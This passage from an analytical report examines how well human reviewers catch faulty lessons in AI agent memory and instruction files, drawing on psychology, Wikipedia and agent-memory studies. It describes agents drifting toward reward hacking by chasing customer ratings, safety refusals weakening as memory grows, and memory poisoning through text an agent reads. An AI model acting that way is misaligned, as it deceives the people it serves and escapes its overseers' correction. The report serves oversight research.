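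The proposed remedy is a file system that holds back the agent's changes until the user reviews them all together at the end. It still prompts the user immediately about actions that can't be undone, such as reading a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents were as successful as before and interrupted the user less. Fewer prompts should make people less likely to click out of habit, though the result doesn't show that they answer the remaining prompts more carefully.

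### Memory reviews that invite habit

How often a product asks for approval is probably the most important condition. Augment Code's Memory Review and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot can ask about a new memory in the middle of any task, much like a permission prompt. A dream in Anthropic's service might produce one large set of changes a month. With one review a month, the manager is less likely to form a habit of approving without scrutiny, but the text is long, and the experiments on change size suggest that she will miss a larger share of its defects. Nobody has measured whether frequent requests or long reviews do more harm. A weekly edit of moderate length seems a reasonable compromise.

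Small changes have a similar drawback. A reviewer can check a single lesson thoroughly in a minute, but a single lesson looks harmless, and the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant requests that seemed limited. Lesson 7 lost only six words. A product could counter this by marking only the few edits that remove a condition or affect payments. If it marked every edit, people would soon learn to ignore the mark.

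A memory edit also lacks most of the signals that make users of coding agents stop and read. It writes to a file, but it adds only a sentence of notes and requires no password or special access. The reviewer often expects it, because the same process produces one after every conversation or every month.

The manager may not become more careful even after a bad edit causes harm. In reports of damaged files where the user's awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, although harm that nobody notices is rarely reported publicly. Someone whose documents have just disappeared is likely to read the next prompt. But a bad lesson about refunds may first affect a customer weeks later, in a conversation the manager never sees, and by then she may have approved several more edits in the same way.

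## How well people check changes to prose

A support manager who reads every word of a memory edit can still miss an error in it. Most of the detection rates so far come from people reading code, but the lessons in an agent's memory are written in prose. Better evidence on how well people check prose comes from psychologists who plant errors in questions, and from Wikipedia, where volunteers check one another's changes to articles.

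### Code and prose in a brain scanner

In *Decoding the representation of code in the brain*, Floyd, Santander and Weimer (2017) directly compared how people review code and prose. They analysed data from 29 students who accepted or rejected changes while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. Some changes were real pull requests with at most ten modified lines. Others were edits to English paragraphs, marked up like tracked changes in Microsoft Word. In a third task, the students judged whether statements about a piece of code were true.

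The researchers then used a program to predict from the brain activity which task a student was doing. It distinguished code review from prose review with 71% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It typically recognized 88% of the prose reviews but only 58% of the code reviews, because it labelled reviews as prose too often. The paper also reports that more skilled programmers treat code and prose more alike, but this result comes from the task of understanding code. For code review, the link with skill was weaker and could be due to chance.

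The difference in brain activity between reviewing code and reviewing prose is a reason not to assume that a good code reviewer is also good at checking lessons. It doesn't show that she is bad at it, because people can have the same error rate on two tasks that produce different brain activity. Some of the difference may have little to do with reviewing, since code and prose look different on a screen and the students had 60 seconds for code but only 30 for prose.

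The prose edits came from a writing textbook and a study guide for a college entrance test. A student could judge each edit from the paragraph alone, without knowing whether its content was true. The support manager has the harder task of catching sentences that are well written but false.

### Errors that readers know but don't notice

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) warned participants that some questions might be distorted, and people who knew the facts still fell for the illusion 52.3% of the time. That experiment had only four distorted questions. In a second one, participants judged statements as true or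 false, and the rate fell to 26.5%. Nobody was fooled when the question named Nixon, so the wrong name also has to resemble the right one.

Speckmann and Unkelbach made the error easier to report by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. Participants still fell for the illusion 49% of the time in one experiment and 53% in another. Leaving out people who didn't know the relevant fact hardly changed the 53% figure.

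Several experiments tested whether something could help readers. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, lists the results of the first three in this table, and the last is by Speckmann and Unkelbach:

| Experiment | Help for the reader | Fell for the illusion with help | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brédart and Docquier, 1989 | Underlining and capitals on the wrong word | 14% | 32% (another word marked) |
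| Van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 1997 | Instructions that stressed accuracy | 18% | 33% (balanced instructions) |
| Reder and Kusbit, 1991 | Studying the correct facts beforehand | 31% | 35% |
| Speckmann and Unkelbach | Winning or losing 30 cents per question | 40% | 48% |

The first result favors diffs, which mark changed words. If consolidation changes a single word and gets it wrong, the diff marks that word. If it rewrites the whole sentence, the diff may mark everything, and the wrong word no longer stands out. Marks may also make people more likely to reject a sentence without making them better at telling good sentences from bad ones, a possibility Büttner notes for several of the experiments.

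It is more surprising that studying the facts helped so little. A manager who reads the refund policy before she opens the memory edit may still overlook a lesson that contradicts the policy. This is another reason to show the policy next to the lesson, so she doesn't have to rely on her memory.

More time helps some readers. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, told 100 people that some questions were impossible to answer and showed them an example. Participants first had to answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses. Then they saw the question again and could take as long as they liked:

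| | Rushed answer correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 89% | 92% |
| Distorted questions | 20% | 36% |

A second experiment with a stricter time limit had almost the same final results, 91% and 34%. In the first experiment, participants corrected only about one in five of their wrong answers to distorted questions. They could have thought longer, but most of them probably saw no reason to.

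They did have some sense that something was wrong. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 72% for rushed wrong answers to distorted questions, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound questions. A review tool with only "approve" and "discard" buttons doesn't record this doubt. A third button for "not sure" would let the manager send a lesson to a colleague without explaining what bothers her, though the experiments didn't test one.

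Making readers more suspicious also leads them to make more mistakes on sound text. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, a hard-to-read font helped people notice distorted questions, but they also gave fewer correct answers to a sound one. Participants in Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment answered "can't say" to about 11% of the sound questions. If the manager rejected the same share of the nine sound changes in the invented edit, she would reject about one of them.

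### A plausible lesson with one wrong word

Suppose the invented memory edit included another lesson: "When a customer reports a double charge, pass the case to the sales team." The manager knows that the billing team handles double charges. But sales also deals with customers and money, so the sentence fits what she expects to read. She would notice a lesson that sent the case to the catering team, just as people notice the error when a question puts Nixon on the ark.

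This suggests that the wrong refund period in lesson 4 is harder to catch than it seemed. She has to know that the period is 30 days to spot the error, but she could know that and still miss it. She caught it in the example, and the diff helped by showing the 30 next to the 60.

The trivia experiments probably overstate how often a reviewer would miss such details, because people searching for the answer to a question pay less attention to the wrong word in it. Büttner lists an experiment by Kamas, Reder and Ayers in which people who only had to look for distortions noticed 62% of them, compared with 40% for people who also had to answer the questions. Here too, part of the gap may arise because the first group was more willing to reject questions in general. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite evidence that experts fall for the illusion less.

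However, half of the questions in the experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach and by Beucler and colleagues were distorted, whereas most lessons in a real memory edit are sound, which could make a reviewer less watchful. Given these opposing influences, it would not be surprising if an attentive manager missed a third of the plausible wrong details that she knew enough to catch.

A 1987 experiment by Baker and Wagner came closer to reviewing. According to Büttner, participants read short factual paragraphs and underlined any false information. They found 80% of it when it was in a main clause and 69% when it was in a subordinate clause. The rates are fairly high, perhaps because the false statements were less well disguised than Moses. The difference matters for lessons because an applicability condition, such as "if the customer is on the old plan", often sits in a subordinate clause, where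 people would be less likely to notice that it was wrong.

A missed error may also make the next one harder to catch. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that overlooking such errors harmed people's memory. Beucler and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people who have read distorted questions do worse when later asked for the correct facts. A manager who approves the lesson about the sales team might therefore be less sure next month which team handles double charges.

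### Sentences with two meanings

A lesson can also mislead an agent because it is ambiguous, even if no word in it is wrong. One invented example is "Refund customers who complain within 30 days." The manager knows that customers have 30 days to claim a refund, so she reads it as a limit on when they can complain. It can also mean that the agent has 30 days to refund anyone who complains. An agent that reads it this way would refund a customer who complained after a year.

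Requirements documents have the same problem, since two programmers can read one sentence differently and build different programs without either noticing the other meaning. The rates at which people miss semantic illusions don't apply to ambiguity. Someone who doesn't notice that a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah has failed to compare a word with what she knows. The manager did make that comparison, and the lesson is correct as she read it.

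Rereading the lesson is unlikely to help, because she knows the policy and will probably read the same meaning into it. Writing down how the agent should answer a typical customer, as in perspective-based reading, might not help either, because she might choose a customer who complained after a week. The two meanings lead to different answers only in a case such as the complaint after a year. A second person who doesn't know the policy might think of that case, and a test in which the agent answers several invented customers before the lesson takes effect might include it.

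### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is probably the largest place where people review changes to prose, and it publishes the text before and after every revision. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoaxes from the English edition. These were whole articles about things that didn't exist, such as a language supposedly spoken on an island in California.

Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles soon after their creation. They got to 80% within an hour and 95% within a day. The researchers measured how long each hoax then lasted before an editor flagged it:

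| Time since the first check | Share of hoaxes that editors had flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

Wikipedia editors caught most hoaxes at the first check and few afterwards, probably because the first check removed the obvious ones. A hoax that survived the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. One article about an invented conflict held "good article" status for about five years. If memory review works similarly, the defects that the manager misses will be hard to spot, and later readers won't find them quickly either.

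The 90% doesn't measure detection effectiveness, because the total includes only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught. Fagan's 82% has the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues also trained a program to recognize hoaxes, and when they ran it on Wikipedia's past revisions, it found some that editors had never discovered.

The figures also leave out single false facts in otherwise correct articles, because Wikipedia has no tag for them that researchers could count. An example is the false claim that a living journalist had been suspected of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. A memory edit with one wrong lesson among eleven sound ones is more like an article with one such error than one that is entirely false.

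Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked which was the hoax. Participants could not search the web or follow links. They chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would have scored about the same by recognizing a third of the hoaxes and guessing the rest.

The researchers' program got 86% right on the same pairs. It had the advantage of information from outside the article, such as how many other articles had mentioned the subject before and what else the creator had edited. People tended to trust articles that were well formatted. Wikipedia's editors may do the same, since the real articles they wrongly flagged looked even less like typical Wikipedia articles than the hoaxes did.

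A manager who spends six minutes on twelve lessons and opens no other file is in much the same position as these participants. She may be worse off because a language model writes true and false lessons in the same tidy form. But she knows her company, while the participants had probably never heard of most of the subjects. A product could give her some of the program's advantage by showing how many conversations support a lesson and linking to them. She might still not suspect Lesson 11, because many satisfied customers could support it.

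### Edits held for approval

Several language editions of Wikipedia hold back changes by new and unregistered users until a trusted user approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. With Anthropic's dreams, an agent can similarly keep using the old memory store while a person reviews the new one.

*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared activity in 17 editions before and after this system was introduced. The system was very effective at keeping low-quality contributions from public view. The researchers expected people to contribute less once they had to wait for approval, but they found at most moderate effects, with some evidence that the system discouraged users without accounts.

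This supports holding memory edits for review instead of deleting bad lessons afterwards, since an agent can't act on a lesson it hasn't received. It is weaker evidence that reviewers will recognize bad lessons. Wikipedia's approval step is meant to stop vandalism and obvious mistakes, so a reviewer could follow the rules and still approve a neatly written sentence with a false date.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether people write more carefully when they know that someone will check their work, and found little sign that contributions improved. For an agent, any such effect would depend on developers passing the reviewer's rejections back to the model that writes the lessons. Otherwise, the model could propose the same bad lesson after the next batch of conversations.

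Wikipedia's system also automatically stops checking registered users once they meet certain thresholds, which vary between editions. This resembles the optional setting in *memorywire* that approves familiar types of change. A good record is some evidence of a person's good intentions, and the Wikipedia check is largely meant to catch bad ones. But a model's good record on one topic doesn't show that it understands another. For example, it could write fifty good lessons about greetings without understanding refunds.

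### Reviewing for an agent

Reviewers are best at catching defects visible on the surface, such as a page full of insults or a sentence that breaks off. These defects matter a great deal on Wikipedia, because people read the articles, but less in agent memory, because an agent can usually follow a clumsy lesson if its meaning is clear. A manager who spends her six minutes improving the wording may therefore not change the agent's behaviour.

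Reviewers tend to need outside knowledge to find the defects that change the agent's behaviour. A tool that asks the manager to read more slowly might help her notice a conflict with something she knows, such as the refund period, but not a conflict with a policy file she hasn't opened.

The consequences of a mistaken approval also differ. A Wikipedia article can have thousands of readers, and any of them may doubt a claim, look it up and correct it. A lesson may have only one human reader, and after that only the agent reads it. People who read that Moses built the ark often take the sentence to be about Noah, which does no harm. The manager may likewise read "sales" in the lesson about double charges, think of billing and approve it, but the agent may then send the customer to sales.

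## How agent memory goes wrong, and what a diff shows of it

How much a support manager catches also depends on which defects her agent's memory contains. In the review experiments, researchers chose and planted the defects. In agent memory, most defects probably come from the model that writes the lessons, though outsiders can also plant entries through text the agent reads. Some of these defects are obvious in a diff, but others show up only in the conversations behind a lesson, in lessons the edit leaves unchanged, or in what the agent does later.

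### Useful lessons that get worse with rewriting

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model keeps rewriting its lessons as new experience comes in. The agents did simulated household chores, science experiments, online shopping and tasks in everyday apps. They also solved puzzles that the researchers generated. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the agent has to write a program that makes the same change. The change might be to keep only the largest shape, or to erase everything outside a frame.

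Memory often helped at first and then lost its value. In the shopping task, the agent scored 0.20 without memory, 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples, and 0.20 again with lessons from 128.

One test used 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them again with the correct solutions available, updating the lessons in its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives 46%.) When the model instead wrote its lessons in a single pass over all 19 puzzles, it still solved them all.

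Ten repeats made the contrast less dramatic. On average, GPT-5.4 solved 56% of the puzzles after repeated updates and 70% after a single pass. Either a single pass also does harm, or the model had been partly lucky when it solved all 19 the first time. Luck was certainly involved. Zhang and colleagues went on to test all 33 puzzles that the model solved in at least half of ten attempts without memory. If it could always solve the original 19, they would be among the 33, and its average without memory would have to be at least 79%. It was 58.5%:

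| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average share solved | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after the first round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after the tenth round | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

A fall of 20 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the damage than a fall of 46. The last column is more worrying than the averages, because it shows that after the first round GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles in ten attempts. A model that solves a puzzle half the time would fail it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. GPT-5.4's average hardly moved because it solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have made the agent more dependable on some puzzles and unable to do others. A company that tracks only its agent's average success rate could miss such a change.

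The researchers also let a coding agent manage its own memory with four other models, free to inspect, revise and delete lessons as it liked:

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so chance would produce some decline from it, and comparing the last column with the first is safer. Claude Sonnet 5 kept a gain of eight points, GLM 5.2 ended where it began, and the other two finished ten points lower than without memory. Each percentage covers 50 puzzles, so ten points is a difference of only five puzzles. Chance may also explain some of the decline in seven published memory systems in the paper, each of which fell from its best score in at least one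 setting.

Agents did far better with the original records of solved puzzles than with lessons drawn from them. On new puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 77% with the records, 43% with lessons it had to update after every puzzle, and 39% with no memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the records and consolidate them into lessons only selectively. Keeping the records would also help a reviewer, who can't check where a lesson came from if the conversation behind it is gone.

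The model also did better with less frequent updates, solving 59% when it updated its lessons after every 32 puzzles. This somewhat supports consolidating once a month rather than after every conversation, although the monthly edit is longer and harder to review.

These experiments used puzzles rather than customer cases and involved far more updates than a support agent would get from monthly consolidation, so the size of the decline doesn't carry over to support agents. The same kinds of damage probably would occur, because they arise from summarizing varied cases in a few sentences.

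### Three ways in which lessons go wrong

One cause is wrong grouping, in which the model combines cases that need different treatment. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked through 19 puzzles of six types ten times, and its memory shrank to one lesson about shapes inside a frame, which was correct for frame puzzles. On a new puzzle that required erasing every shape of one colour, the model got all ten test grids right without memory and none with it. It mistook the shape it should have erased for a frame and followed the lesson.

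A reviewer who read that lesson would find nothing wrong with it, because the problem was that the other lessons were missing. A diff shows a deletion only in the edit that makes it. In one update that the paper prints in full, the model had just solved two frame puzzles. It wrote two lessons about them and dropped the only existing lesson, which was about joining two grids side by side. The update included no reason for the deletion, and none was required, because under the model's instructions any old lesson it didn't mention would be deleted. A reviewer could see the deletion and ask about it, but if she approved it, later diffs would not show that the lesson had ever existed.

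Wrong grouping can also add text. If consolidation combined conversations about cancelling a free trial with ones about cancelling a paid subscription, the manager would see one tidy lesson about cancelling. She might notice that it fits only one of the two cases, but the diff wouldn't show that it came from both.

Lessons can also lose the conditions under which they apply. The experiments used six types of household chore, only one of which required a desk lamp. After 200 updates, 21 of the 38 lessons in one agent's memory contained some version of "always illuminate targets with the desklamp". The agent completed 41 of 48 test chores with the ten lessons it started with, 22 after the updates, and 19 without any memory. GPT-5-nano, a small model, rewrote the lessons, so a stronger model might have done less damage.

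A diff shows this defect clearly when a condition disappears in one step, because the deleted words are on the screen. But conditions can also disappear gradually. One lesson began as advice on how to examine one object with the help of another. By update 80 it had become general advice to choose the simplest useful action. By update 200 it told the agent to prioritize actions that advance its current goal, which any agent does anyway. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before might have approved every step. Seeing the oldest version alongside the latest would make the drift easier to notice.

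The same memory system counted votes for each lesson, and the count for this one rose from 28 to 99 while the lesson gradually lost its content. The system added a vote for every edit and never reset the count when an edit changed the lesson's meaning. If a product shows this count beside a lesson, a reviewer will naturally take it as a reason to trust the lesson.

The third cause is overfitting, in which lessons fit a narrow set of cases too closely. When Zhang and colleagues fed the model many puzzles of one type, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A lesson from the household chores was to put a heated mug in the cabinet, although other chores of the same type require a shelf or a countertop.

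A reviewer can suspect that "mug" and "cabinet" are too specific without technical knowledge, but she needs to know what other tasks the agent will get. If consolidation follows a week in which one bank's card payments failed, the support manager knows that payments also fail for other reasons. The diff doesn't show whether a lesson rests on three similar conversations or three hundred varied ones, which is another reason for a product to show the number and dates of the conversations that support each lesson.

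### Harmful lessons that read well

Some lessons did harm although a sensible person would probably have approved them. In the shopping task, one lesson told the agent to go to the next page of search results if the first had no plausible match, and to keep looking until a suitable product appeared. Zhang and colleagues removed this lesson and left the other seven alone:

| | With the lesson | Without it |
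|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini: right purchases in 50 sessions | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini: pages turned | 421 | 181 |
| GPT-5-mini: right purchases in 50 sessions | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini: pages turned | 559 | 246 |

They ran each version only once, so the extra purchases could be due to chance. The drop in page turning is harder to attribute to chance because it is large for both models. The lesson had no rule for when to stop. A careful reviewer could have asked about that, but might also have assumed that the agent would eventually give up, as a person would.

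In the science experiments, an agent scored 7.45 on average with the lessons from the first round of consolidation and −8.66 with those from the twentieth. Both sets cover plants, electrical circuits and melting points in much the same terms, and here too it is hard to tell from the wording which is worse.

The most drastic change was the easiest to notice. In another run with household chores, a single update replaced 50 lessons with one, cutting the memory from 48,506 characters to 1,960. Three agents of different sizes then completed 6 to 13 fewer of the 48 test chores. A reviewer couldn't easily have worked out what was lost, but she would have seen the 50 deletions immediately and could have kept the better memory by rejecting the edit.

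Products could also limit what an edit may do. Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for updating the lessons after every puzzle:

| What the model could do | Puzzles solved after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43% |
| Only add lessons | 50% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70% |
| Keep the original records, with no lessons | 77% |

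They call rewriting the most damaging step, but the table only partly supports this. Restricting the model to adding lessons gained just seven points, about as much as the result with rewriting varied between runs. Allowing deletion as well gained another 14. An edit that only adds and deletes lessons is also easier to review, because every lesson is either new, gone or unchanged. But if the model adds a lesson that contradicts or duplicates an unchanged one, the diff shows only the new text.

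### Memory that changes what the agent pursues

In the earlier refund experiment, the agent's aim drifted from solving customers' problems to collecting high ratings. Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking during deployment. The agent picks up whatever in its memory has coincided with past success. They also describe safety training weakening as an agent gains experience. To test for this, they gave a coding agent requests for harmful code, first without memory and then with the strategies it had drawn from earlier tasks, and measured how often it refused and how often it carried out the request.

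A diff would do little to reveal weakened safety training if the strategies in the agent's memory are ordinary programming advice. No line mentions anything harmful, and the effect appears only when someone makes a harmful request. A company could test for it by sending the agent the same harmful requests before and after each edit.

A drift towards ratings is somewhat easier to spot in the text. The manager could be suspicious of any lesson that justifies an action by a score rather than by what the customer needed, but the model may leave the reason out. The drift can also come from several lessons together. If ten lessons each mention in passing that a customer was pleased with a refund, each may be true and harmless alone, but an agent that reads all ten may still conclude that refunds are the way to succeed.

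### Lessons and code compared

The largest difference between lessons and code is that lessons have no automatic check. A compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules, and tests catch many programs that run but give wrong results. A lesson such as "Cancelling ends access at once" is grammatical even if it is false, so checking its grammar would not catch the error.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, show that automatic checks can work well when the rules are exact. Most of them work at MemTensor, which develops memory systems for agents. They had two language models update the records of linked projects according to fixed rules. When the software accepted everything a DeepSeek model proposed, 13 of the 130 proposals introduced new errors. When it accepted a change only if that change and everything it depended on passed a check, there were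 no new errors. The other model's proposals introduced no errors even without the check, so the check only held back some of its correct changes.

Reviewers need to check what a change depends on, because a change can agree with a record that is wrong. If the agent's memory wrongly says that customers have 60 days to claim a refund, a lesson about reminding them on day 55 is consistent with it, and a reviewer who compares lessons only with one another would approve the new lesson.

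The checks in this study worked because the software could calculate the right answer. Lin and colleagues note that rules in ordinary language would have to be checked for meaning, and that such a check would sometimes accept wrong changes and reject right ones. The closest equivalent to a test suite for lessons is to run the agent on sample tasks before and after an edit, as with the shopping lesson. This requires tasks with known answers, and results vary from run to run, so a lesson that makes the agent fail one task in fifty could easily go unnoticed.

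A lesson also has no fixed effect, whereas a program normally does the same thing each time it gets the same input. A lesson does nothing unless the software puts it into the prompt, and then its effect depends on the model. When 50 household lessons became one, the agent with the smallest model completed 6 fewer chores and the agent with the largest completed 13 fewer. A manager who approved a set of lessons for one model can't be sure they suit the model that replaces it.

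Lessons can also reach further than most code. A function runs only where other code calls it, and a programmer can search for those places. A lesson in a file the agent loads for every session can affect any later task, including tasks nobody considered when approving it. Software that retrieves lessons by topic limits their reach, but then the reviewer has to guess which conversations it will retrieve a lesson for.

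How much a lesson's wording changes is a poor guide to how much its meaning has changed. Lin and colleagues studied this with two invented projects: Cedar, an audit followed by an experiment, and Birch, a report with two citations, one of which needs a decision from its owner. Cedar's audit then finished, while nothing changed for Birch. The model updated the memory four times, twice by rewriting everything and twice by changing only the part about Cedar. All four versions kept the facts that the researchers tested for both projects. But a full rewrite can reword Birch's unchanged state, and a diff would then mark text about Birch that needs no attention.

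The opposite case can result from deleting a single word. The updated memory says that Cedar's experiment, a controlled comparison, has "NOT started". If a later edit dropped the "NOT", the agent might wait for results from an experiment that nobody is running.

Code has both problems too, but programmers can run tests to confirm that renaming a function was harmless, while the reviewer of a reworded lesson has to read all of it. Comparing the wording automatically isn't a good substitute for reading. In the study of Cedar and Birch, a strict check accepted 17 of 28 answers, and a check of their practical consequences accepted 22. The five that only the second check accepted had marked the finished audit as "hold" instead of "reuse", but either word would keep the agent from repeating the audit.

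In other respects lessons are easier to review than code. They are short, and people who can't program can read them. A code reviewer often has to work out what an unfamiliar program is for, but the support manager probably knows more about refunds and cancellations than the developers who set up the agent.

A lesson can also link to the conversation it came from. Such a link would have helped in a case Lin and colleagues found in the notes on one person's real projects. While rewriting the notes, a model wrote that an earlier revision was complete, although nothing in its input supported this. The statement happened to be true, so checking it against the facts would not have exposed the problem, but a reviewer who asked for its source would have found none.

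Rejecting a new lesson is also fairly safe, because the agent carries on as before. Approving a deletion is riskier. In the same real projects, one revision improved the notes for a research plan but dropped what the agent needed for another project's report, although there was room for both. The diff would show the deleted paragraph, but a reviewer who knew only the research plan might not see why it mattered.

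The advantage also depends on being able to reject lessons one at a time. In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, rejecting a whole proposal because one part failed left 19% of the records wrong at the end. Accepting everything left 5% wrong, and accepting only the sound parts left 2%. The experiment had only 12 trials per rule, but it suggests a drawback of products such as Anthropic's dreams, which leave the user to attach or discard a complete store. A manager who finds one bad lesson among many good ones would do better to correct it than to discard the whole store.

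### The three bad lessons in the invented edit

The manager has up to three sources of help with the invented memory edit: the diff, the conversations behind each lesson, and a trial in which the agent answers sample customers. How much each would help depends on the defect:

| Lesson | What the diff shows | What the conversations might show | When a trial would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: refunds within 60 days | "60" in place of "30" | An exception for one customer | A sample customer asks after day 30 |
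| 7: the lost condition | The deleted words | Only customers on the old plan | A sample customer is on the new plan |
| 11: early refunds | The new advice, without the policy | Satisfied customers | The scoring follows the policy |

Lesson 4 is the most like an ordinary bug, because a simple program could compare the number with the policy file. If the 60 days came from a one-time exception by the company, the original conversation would probably show that. The trivia experiments showed that people miss errors about facts they know, so an automatic comparison would be worth having even for a defect this simple.

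This diff is the manager's one good chance to notice that lesson 7 lost its condition, because the old text in next month's diff will already lack it. She would be less likely to notice if consolidation had also reworded the lesson or merged it with another one about cancelling. A trial would reveal the loss only if it included a customer on the new plan.

The extra help could mislead her about lesson 11. The conversations will seem to confirm the lesson, and if the company runs a trial scored by customer satisfaction, the lesson may well count as an improvement.

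## How changes to agent instruction files are reviewed

The closest evidence on how people review lessons comes from instruction files such as AGENTS.md. In open-source projects, most changes to these files leave a public record of who commented and what they wrote.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) classifies the comments on 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 GitHub repositories. The paper is a preprint, and a few of its percentages don't match its counts.

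### From 2,870 pull requests to 792

The researchers started with about 460,000 commits (saved changes) from an archive of public software projects, all of which touched instruction files. They kept changes that they could reconstruct in full and that had gone through a pull request in a repository with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Each pull request also needed at least one review comment from someone other than its author.

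They then asked whether anyone had commented on the instruction file itself, and whether any comment was substantive, meaning that it made an evaluative point about the change. "This folder doesn't exist" counts as substantive, but "looks good to me" and a summary of the file do not.

The researchers used fixed rules to answer the first question for 92% of comments and judged the rest by hand. For the second, two of them independently coded nearly all of the 1,200 pull requests that had a comment on the instruction file. They agreed closely on which comments were substantive, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. (Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.) Their agreement on the type of concern was lower, at 0.72 on average, so the count of substantive reviews is more reliable than the breakdown by type. The coders didn't see who had written a comment, though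 they could probably recognize many AI reviews by their tidy summaries.

| Who commented | Pull requests | With a comment on the instruction file | With a substantive comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 882 | 411 | 242 (27%) |
| AI reviewers only | 484 | 337 | 194 (40%) |
| People and AI reviewers | 530 | 446 | 353 (67%) |
| Other software only | 257 | 6 | 3 (1%) |
| Nobody, apart from automatic notices | 717 | 0 | 0 |
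| Total | 2,870 | 1,200 (41.8%) | 792 (27.6%) |

By these counts, 72.4% of the changes went without a substantive comment on the instruction file. The paper gives 71.9%.

People wrote only some of the substantive comments. The researchers later collected the human comments to test AI reviewers and removed 25 that were mistaken. The remaining comments came from 468 pull requests, so people seem to have raised a sound point about the instruction file in about 16% of all the pull requests.

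Like other approval records, these figures don't show how many changes went unread.

### Instruction files inside larger changes

One likely reason for the lack of comments is that 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, typically four and most often code. In about 700 pull requests, people or AI reviewers commented, but not on the instruction file. A company that logged only whether a change received a review would count all of these as reviewed.

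In 67% of the pull requests, the author only added text to the instruction files, usually by creating a new file. The reviewer then had no old text to compare with the new. At least a third of the pull requests carried an explicit sign, such as a label added by the tool, that an AI had written or helped write them. The true share is probably higher, because not everyone mentions using AI.

Of people's comments on instruction files, 73.9% were substantive and 18.9% were bare approvals. The approval figure leaves out many approvals, because a bare approval counted automatically only if the pull request changed nothing except instruction files. If a reviewer wrote "looks good to me" under a change to 30 code files and one instruction file, the researchers generally could not tell whether the approval covered the instruction file.

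### Changes that nobody commented on

Including only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author inflates the share of changes with a substantive review, because it leaves out those that the author merged alone or a colleague approved without commenting. Including only popular repositories may also inflate the share, since small projects have fewer people available to review.

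*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, had no such requirement. In January 2026, the researchers selected the instruction files of 100 popular projects and found 383 pull requests that had changed them. They excluded conversations that involved only bots, consisted of people replying to bots, or did not discuss the instruction file. This left 17 pull requests (4%), of which only two discussed a problem with the file.

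In the larger study, people commented on the instruction file in between 14% and 30% of the pull requests. The figure is a range because the table doesn't separate human comments from AI comments when both reviewed the same change. The gap between 4% and at least 14% suggests that the selection made a real difference, although the two teams defined a relevant comment differently. The count of two problems is also strict, because dos Santos and colleagues were looking for general bad habits, such as letting a file grow too long, and may have passed over a correction to a single command.

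Both studies leave out changes that developers saved directly to the project without a pull request. Nobody had a chance to review those changes before they took effect.

### Sixteen kinds of concern

Yang and colleagues sorted the substantive comments into 16 categories. The percentages below are shares of all comments on instruction files by people (2,687) or by AI reviewers (2,042), including approvals and summaries:

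| Concern | What the reviewer questions | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Spelling, grammar or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Executability | A command or link that won't work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Consistency | A conflict with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Factual accuracy | A false statement about the project | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Staleness | Something that used to be true | 2.8% | 0.2% |
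| Fabrication | Something that never existed there | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Conciseness | Repetition or wordiness | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | Advice too vague to act on | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Completeness | A missing rule, step or example | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Loading | Whether the agent will see the rule when it should | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Wrong mechanism | A rule that software should enforce | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Security | Exposed secrets or excessive permissions | 1.6% | 1.8% |
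| Placement | Good advice in the wrong file | 3.6% | 0.6% |
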